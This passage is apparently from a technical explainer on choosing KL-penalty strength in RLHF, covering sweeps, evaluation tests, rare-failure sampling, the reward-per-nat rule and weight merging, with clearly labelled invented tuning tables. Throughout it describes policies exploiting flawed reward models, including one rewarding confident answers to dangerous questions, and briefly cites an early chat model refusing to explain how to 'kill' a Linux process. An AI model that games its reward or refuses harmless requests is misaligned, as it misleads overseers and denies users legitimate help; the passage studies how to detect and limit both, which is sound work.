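*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the method to a single reward model based on a language model, as a baseline for its own approach. It finds the proxy point from runs without KL regularisation, scored by a gold reward model. This could make the threshold slightly too low. In experiments by Gao's team, runs with a KL penalty had higher proxy scores at the same divergence and gold reward. If that holds here, a policy trained with the penalty reaches the threshold before its true reward peaks. The lost reward should be small, because the true reward curve is flat near its peak.

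### Penalties that vary by response or stage

A controller applies the same coefficient β to everything the policy writes at a given point in training. The penalty's strength can also vary by prompt, response or token. Varying β by prompt is simplest, because the formula for the target policy already applies to each prompt separately.

The clearest test of a selective penalty in language models is KL-Cov, the entropy method from Cui's team, which outscored plain GRPO in mathematics. KL-Cov penalizes selected tokens only for diverging from the policy that generated the batch, so the result supports selectively limiting each update more than selectively limiting total drift.

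*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) varies a KL term by token to shorten reasoning. The term corrects each token's advantage using a score averaged over neighbouring tokens. In the paper's ablation, this correction affected the updates only when it was fairly strong. The method also rewards core tokens and penalises redundant ones. Raising the redundancy penalty from 0.05 to 0.08 cut responses from 2,291 to 1,806 tokens with almost no change in accuracy, and a larger reward for core tokens then brought accuracy to 39.9% at 2,179 tokens. Plain GRPO scored 42.3% with 4,461 tokens, so the method roughly halved response length but lost 2.4 percentage points of accuracy. These figures do not show whether it reduced reward exploitation.

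A different rule makes the penalty stronger for responses that score well. Zhu, Wang and colleagues tested it on an image generator, not a language model, in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (March 2026). They scaled each image's raw score to between 0 and 1 and multiplied the KL coefficient by the result. This let the model change quickly on low-scoring images but kept it closer to the original on high-scoring ones, where exploits of the reward are most likely. In the ablation, training was faster with minimal loss of image quality. The rule also raises the average coefficient as scores improve, without a schedule. For example, the coefficient rises by 50% on average when the average scaled score goes from 0.6 to 0.9.

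The three-answer example suggests what such a rule could do for text. Scaled to between 0 and 1, the proxy scores are 0 for the ordinary answer, 1/3 for the better answer and 1 for the exploit. Suppose the penalty is part of the reward and its coefficient is β times the scaled score. Training stops changing the policy when reward minus penalty is the same for every answer. The ordinary answer has no reward and no penalty, so the other two must also come out at zero:

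$$1=\frac{\beta}{3}\ln\frac{\pi(\text{better})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{better})},\qquad 3=\beta\,\ln\frac{\pi(\text{exploit})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{exploit})}$$

Both logarithms equal 3/β, so the better answer and the exploit become more common by the same factor, although the exploit scores three times as much. At β = 2.16 that factor is 4:

| Penalty | Ordinary | Better | Exploit | Mean true reward |
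|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for all answers, β = 1.2 | 78.9% | 20.0% | 1.1% | 0.15 |
| Proportional to score, β = 2.16 | 60% | 40% | 0.4% | 0.38 |

The rule would hold back the top-scoring answer equally whether or not it was really the best. Adding a constant to every reward would also change each answer's penalty under this rule, though it leaves the usual target policy unchanged. The rule therefore suits an image score with a natural zero better than a reward model trained on comparisons, whose zero point is arbitrary.

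## Choosing a setting from measurements

Developers who use an adaptive penalty still have to choose a number, whether a KL target, a reward threshold or a starting coefficient. The right number depends on errors in the reward that they may not have found yet, so they train models at several settings and test them in ways that the reward did not influence.

### Sweeping the coefficient

The target policy depends on exp(w·r/β), so equal steps in β have unequal effects. Lowering β from 0.02 to 0.01 doubles the exponent, while lowering it from 0.11 to 0.10 raises the exponent by only 10%. A sweep should therefore change β by a roughly constant factor, using values such as 1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01.

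Thinking Machines describes a β of 0.01 as light regularisation, 0.05 as moderate and 0.1 or more as strong, and suggests adjusting from there based on reward curves. A reward curve can show that β is too high for the policy to learn, but not that it is too low, because an exploit raises the training reward just as a real improvement does. Testing on new prompts won't reveal the exploit if the same reward model scores them. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, contrasts this with overfitting, which shows up as worse results on new examples.

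A more useful plot has KL divergence on the horizontal axis and an independent measure of quality on the vertical axis, with one curve per run and one point per checkpoint. If the curves for different penalty coefficients overlap, as they did in Gao's experiment, the penalty works much like early stopping. If a run with a higher coefficient scores better at the same divergence, the penalty has also improved the direction in which the model changed.

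Published sweeps of the KL coefficient, β, show quite different patterns. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares three values on general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction following, and the middle value, 0.03, gave the best final results on all three. The method also adjusts an exploration weight whenever β changes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of β. In *iGRPO* (2026), a coefficient of 0.0001 scored highest on reasoning tasks, at 70.23%, but the differences were small enough that the final recipe uses zero, which is simpler to run. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Advantage* (2026) sweeps β for a one-billion-parameter summariser. Higher values kept the divergence low but limited exploration, and the paper's own method, which suppresses only the updates where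 the reward model seems unreliable, reached a higher peak.

Small differences in a sweep are often noise. With 500 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. Reliably telling a true win rate of 60% from one of 63% takes about 4,100 comparisons for each model. Picking the checkpoint with the highest score also biases that score upward. If 50 checkpoints were equally good and their errors independent, the highest score would be about five points too high on average. The chosen checkpoint therefore needs a second test on new prompts.

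### What each test can detect

No single measure of quality covers every way a run can fail:

| Test | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on separate comparisons | Exploits specific to the training reward model | Errors that both models share |
| Human comparisons | Responses that people like less despite high scores | Errors that people don't notice, and rare failures |
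| Capability tests | Lost skills in mathematics, coding and so on | Changes in tone, honesty or variety |
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous | Excessive refusal | Compliance with harmful requests |
| Searches for harmful outputs | Rare failures of the kinds searched for | Kinds that nobody thought to look for |

Developers can score every checkpoint with a separate reward model because doing so takes little compute. In the split-dataset experiment from Lambert's textbook, gains on the training reward model stopped producing gains on the test reward model after about 150,000 training samples. Human comparisons cost more, so developers might reserve them for a few promising checkpoints.

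Tests for excessive refusal matter because a model that refuses everything does very well in a search for harmful outputs. Lambert gives the example of an early chat model that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, on the grounds that it could not help harm living beings. The KL penalty alone is a poor guide to excessive refusal. Lambert says the accepted remedy is to change the training data.

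Developers can also watch a run for early signs of trouble before any of these tests. von Csefalvay (2025), in *The post-training instrument cluster*, suggests the following warning signs:

| Measure | Warning sign | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Near zero throughout | β too high |
| KL divergence | Grows without levelling off | β too low, or learning rate too high |
| Reward | Varies widely from step to step | Unstable updates |
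| Share of tokens clipped | Above 30% | Updates too large |
| Average response length | More than 30% from its starting value | Exploiting a length bias, or avoiding penalties by saying little |
| Variation in response length | Shrinks although the average is stable | Responses converging on one template |

These are one practitioner's rules of thumb, and no experiments support the thresholds. Some of the warning signs can also be harmless. For example, a model that learns to reason at length should write longer responses. Lambert notes that a very large KL divergence can simply indicate a bug.

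### How many samples a rare failure needs

Suppose developers sample 3,000 responses and find no harmful ones. The true rate could still be near 1 in 1,000, since at that rate about 5% of samples this size would contain no harmful responses. In general, finding no failures in n samples gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate. To rule out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence, developers need about three million samples without a failure.

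Comparing two KL coefficients takes even more responses. Developers need about 23,500 from each model to reliably detect that lowering β has raised the rate of harmful outputs from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000.

The choice of prompts matters too, because failures can be concentrated in a few of them. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that some prompts produced a harmful output only after 10,000 or more samples, and that small changes to a prompt could alter the estimated probability. Its method combines rare-event statistics with *steering*, adjusting a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. The classical statistical approach is to sample from a model that misbehaves more often and correct for the difference. If a steered model gives harmful outputs 10% of the time, and the original model is 10,000 times less likely to write each of them,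 the original produces such outputs about once in 100,000 samples. A few hundred samples can then give an estimate that would otherwise take millions, provided that the steered model produces the same kinds of harm as the original.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small test instead. For each query, they measure the probability that the model produces the unwanted behaviour. The largest probability in a set of queries grows predictably as the set grows, so they can forecast the worst case among many more queries. Their forecasts worked for sets up to about 1,000 times larger than the test set.

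If developers have examples of harmful responses, they can also compute the probability of each one under each checkpoint without sampling. A steep rise from the reference policy is a warning, but this check can miss a rise in the probability of the same harmful content worded differently.

### Predicting the plot before training

Part of the quality plot is available before any training. Developers sample responses from the reference policy and give each one a proxy reward r and an independent quality score q. They can then estimate the target policy's average quality for any β, with w = 1, by reweighting the samples:

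$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[q]\approx\frac{\sum_i q_i\,e^{r_i/\beta}}{\sum_i e^{r_i/\beta}}$$

This is the reweighting that Ziegler's team used to find the highest achievable reward. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) develop it into a planning tool that gives both the reward and the KL divergence for a range of coefficients. On a summarisation task and a safety task, the reward estimates usually converged with fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt. Convergence was slower at small β, where a few high-scoring samples dominate the sums.

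The samples may contain none of the rare exploits that matter most. In the three-answer example, 1,000 samples from the reference policy contain no exploit 37% of the time, and estimated quality then keeps rising as β falls. Real runs also produce policies that differ from the target policy. Monteiro Paes and colleagues searched extensively for good PPO and GRPO settings, yet both methods fell far short of the predicted maximum reward at every divergence tested. A sweep is still necessary, but the prediction can help to choose its range, as can the number of human comparisons, which puts a rough limit on the useful KL budget.

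### The reward-per-nat rule

Harris, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability*, propose choosing the β that gives the most reward per nat of divergence. Taken literally, this would always favour an almost unchanged model, because the first nats bring the largest gains. The rule therefore subtracts a margin ρ, the smallest gain that would make training worthwhile:

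$$\max_\pi\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r]-\rho}{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

Call the highest achievable ratio β*. No policy's gain beyond the margin can then exceed β* times its divergence, and for the best policy the two are equal. That policy therefore also maximises the ordinary penalised objective with coefficient β*. Writing π_β for the target policy at coefficient β, this gives a balance equation:

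$$M(\beta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r]-\rho-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\beta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=0$$

M is positive when β is below β* and negative when it is above, so developers can find β* by bisection:

1. Estimate the mean reward of the reference policy, and subtract that mean plus ρ from every reward.
2. Set a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit that is certainly too high.
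3. Train a policy at the midpoint and measure its reward and KL divergence on fresh samples.
4. If M is positive, make the midpoint the new lower limit. If M is negative, make it the new upper limit.
5. Repeat until the limits are within ε of each other.

The search takes log₂(β_high/ε) training runs, rounded up, where β_high is the initial upper limit and ε is the precision at which the search stops. With β_high = 1 and ε = 0.01, it takes seven runs. Near β*, M is close to zero, so determining its sign takes more samples. In the experiments, the researchers used a large fixed sample and accepted whatever sign it gave.

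In the three-answer example, with ρ = 0.055 and an upper limit of 4, the search tries 2 (too high), 1 (too low), 1.5 (too high), 1.25 (too high) and 1.125 (too low). After five runs it has narrowed β* to between 1.125 and 1.25. The exact answer is 1.2, where the true reward happens to peak, but other margins lead elsewhere:

| Margin ρ | Chosen β | Exploit | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.029 | 2 | 0.4% | 0.13 |
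| 0.055 | 1.2 | 1.1% | 0.15 |
| 0.071 | 1 | 1.7% | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 19.8% | −0.63 |

The rule uses only the proxy reward, so it works the same way even when most of the added reward comes from exploits. It replaces the choice of β with the choice of ρ, or equivalently of where to set zero reward. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the rule gives β* = σ²/(2ρ) and the resulting policy gains exactly 2ρ in proxy reward, so choosing the margin ρ amounts to choosing the size of that gain.

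Harris and colleagues tested the rule as a form of continual learning, where a model should gain a new skill without losing old ones. The only prompt was "Once upon a time", the reward was response length, and the skill to preserve was coherence, as judged by GPT-5-mini. Each run had 15 training steps with 400 responses per step. They compared each ten-run search with a grid of ten coefficients.

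For Qwen3-8B with ρ = 0.1, the policies that wrote the longest responses were less coherent, and the most coherent policies wrote shorter ones. Two independent searches both chose β = 0.0085, near the bend in the curve. For Llama-3.2-1B, the searches also ended near the bend, with these coefficients:

| Margin ρ | First upper limit | Chosen β |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 19.05 | 0.093 |
| 0.1 | 1.95 | 0.084 |
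| 0.2 | 0.935 | 0.060 |

A twentyfold increase in the margin lowered the chosen β by only about a third, so the result was less sensitive to ρ than the bell-curve formula suggests. That formula also gives the upper limits in the table, which were 15 to 205 times higher than the chosen values. Short training runs may partly explain this. M is defined for the best policy at each β, so a run that stops before reaching that policy underestimates M, and the search then lowers β.

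The search has a modest advantage over the grid. Half of the Qwen grid was below 0.001, so ten values spread over a more plausible range would have been harder to beat. For Llama with ρ = 0.1, the grid contained a value within 8% of the one the search found. The clearest benefit of the search is that it produces a single value, so developers don't have to pick one from a grid. The researchers call the evidence preliminary, and an experiment with one prompt and a length reward can't show how the rule performs with a reward model that has serious errors.

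### Adjusting a model after training

Every new coefficient in a sweep requires another training run, but developers can make several adjustments to a run they have already finished. Choosing an earlier checkpoint takes the fewest resources, since it requires only storage and testing. *WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) describes this as typical practice. However, developers can choose only among policies the run produced, and there may be no good checkpoint if the policy learned an exploit early.

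Another option, described earlier, is to mix the reference and trained models at generation time. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* tests how closely this imitates training at a different β. The researchers trained a summariser at β = 0.1, used mixing to imitate values from 0.2 to 0.01, and also trained a new model at each value. A large language model judged summaries of 1,000 posts. The mixed and retrained models had similar win rates, and both sets of results showed that 0.1 was too high. In another experiment, the results from mixing correctly showed that the original β was too low.

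Mixing becomes unreliable when it exaggerates the trained model's changes instead of softening them. In a test where a model had to rewrite arguments without adding claims, doubling the changes reduced invented content, but multiplying them by five made the model copy the arguments word for word and insert stray characters. Mixing also can't predict exploits that never appeared in the original run, though they might appear in a new run at a lower β. Because mixing requires running two models for every response, the researchers suggest using it only to find promising coefficients and then retraining at those.

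Developers can avoid the extra generation cost by averaging the two models' weights instead:

$$\theta_\eta=(1-\eta)\,\theta_{\text{start}}+\eta\,\theta_{\text{trained}}$$

Here θ stands for a model's weights, and η runs from 0 (the starting model) to 1 (the trained model). For small changes, the reward gain is roughly proportional to η and the KL divergence to η², so moving halfway back to the starting model keeps about half the gain with about a quarter of the divergence. Ramé and colleagues found that moving back towards the starting model reduced the divergence proportionally more than the reward.

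The full WARP method trains two or more policies separately, each with a KL penalty measured from a moving average of its own recent weights. It then merges the policies and moves the merged model partway back towards the initial weights. The result can become the starting point for another round. A seven-billion-parameter Gemma model was trained this way at β = 0.1. With a fixed reference policy, the same coefficient made the reward level off early, while at β = 0 the divergence reached 200 nats within about 1,000 steps. Moving the merged model back towards the initial weights gave more reward at a given divergence than any checkpoint from the merged runs.

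The model's results in human-style side-by-side comparisons with other models improved for three rounds and then stalled. After the third round, it scored 66.8% on a school mathematics test, compared with 55.6% for the latest official Gemma release, although the two models may differ in more than the merging. Three rounds with two policies each take six reinforcement learning runs, so the method does not reduce the training needed. The team had no stronger reward model to use as an independent check, and it acknowledges that its own reward model was accurate only at low divergence.

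More recent work suggests that models trained by reinforcement learning are well suited to averaging. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) merges models trained for different tasks. One merging method lowered the IF score by 28.7% for models trained on fixed examples, but by 0.3% to 2.6% for models trained with three reinforcement learning algorithms. *Spectral Rewiring for Exploration, Purification, and Model Merging* (2026) notes that merged models can still do worse than the specialised models they came from. It proposes filtering each model's weight changes before merging, to keep the part that improves reasoning and remove drift.

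Any of these adjustments can leave an exploit partly in place. If the reference policy gives a harmful response once in 15,000 attempts and the trained policy gives it once in 100, a policy that averages their log-probabilities gives it about once in 1,200. Developers therefore have to repeat the search for harmful outputs on the exact model they plan to release.

### An illustrative tuning run

The numbers in this example are invented. A team trains a chat model with a reward model whose scores have a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. Before the sweep, the team sets two requirements. People must prefer the new model to the reference at least 58% of the time, and test results must show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 2,000 outputs are harmful. With 30,000 test responses, the second requirement allows at most eight harmful ones.

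| β | Proxy reward gain | Human win rate | KL (nats per response) | Entropy (nats per token) | Harmful outputs in 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 50% | 0 | 0.95 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 54% | 0.4 | 0.93 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 61% | 3 | 0.88 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 66% | 11 | 0.78 | 6 |
| 0.03 | 3.0 | 63% | 34 | 0.52 | 41 |
| 0.01 | 3.6 | 48% | 80 | 0.21 | 380 |

The proxy reward is highest at β = 0.01, but people prefer the untrained model to the model trained at this setting. At β = 0.03 the model produces too many harmful outputs, and at β = 1 it is safe but improves too little. The workable range therefore includes 0.1 and 0.3, with a lower limit between 0.03 and 0.1 and an upper limit between 0.3 and 1.

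Between those two, β = 0.1 looks better. With 2,000 comparisons per model, its five-point lead in win rate is more than three standard errors, while the difference between three and six harmful outputs could easily be due to chance. The fall in entropy from 0.95 to 0.78 is modest. But 0.1 is also closer to the values where harmful outputs become common, and a run with another random seed might end at a higher divergence. The team should repeat the run with a new seed and test both models on new prompts. If the second run produces 15 harmful outputs, a coefficient near 0.2 would be sensible to try next.

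If the harm were severe, a limit of 1 in 2,000 would be far too lenient, and this test would be far too small. Finding no harmful outputs in 30,000 responses wouldn't rule out a rate of 1 in 20,000.

Under the reward-per-nat rule, the coefficient depends on the margin. A margin of 0.5 gives β = 0.3, a margin of 1.2 gives 0.1, and a margin of about 2 gives 0.03, which fails the safety requirement. The team would need the win rates and harmful-output counts to know which margin to use.

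### When no value passes

Now suppose that the reward model has a worse flaw and gives high scores to confident answers to dangerous questions. The same sweep, again with invented numbers, might look like this:

| β | Proxy reward gain | Human win rate | KL (nats per response) | Entropy (nats per token) | Harmful outputs in 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 51% | 0.5 | 0.94 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 54% | 3.4 | 0.86 | 37 |
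| 0.1 | 2.8 | 55% | 12 | 0.70 | 310 |
| 0.03 | 3.6 | 44% | 37 | 0.41 | 2,900 |
| 0.01 | 4.2 | 29% | 85 | 0.15 | 9,800 |

Only β = 1 meets the safety requirement, and it hardly improves the model. A finer sweep is unlikely to help, because harmful outputs become common well before the win rate gets near 58%. Raising the reward weight would only produce the same results at different coefficients.

*Where to Look* (2026) reports a similar result from a real sweep, in which models learn to reach a target viewpoint by exploring. Training with GRPO lowered the success rate from 24.8% to 15.0% at β = 0.05 and to 9.4% at β = 0.01. The stronger penalty limited the drop, but neither setting improved on the starting model.

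In the invented example, the team should read the harmful responses and check how the reward model scores them. If they outscore good answers to the same prompts, the reward is the problem. The team can collect human comparisons of such responses and retrain the reward model, or cap the reward at the score of a good answer. If the harmful responses don't score highly, the team should look for another cause, such as a training bug or a change the language model learned on other prompts that carried over to these.

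After changing the reward model, the team has to repeat the sweep, because the new scores may have a different scale and different errors. The team also has to check that the change fixed the problem. In one comparison from *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Advantage*, a policy trained with an ensemble of three reward models won only about 6% of the time, whether the models had 410 million or one billion parameters. The paper's own method won 60% of the time with a single one-billion-parameter reward model.
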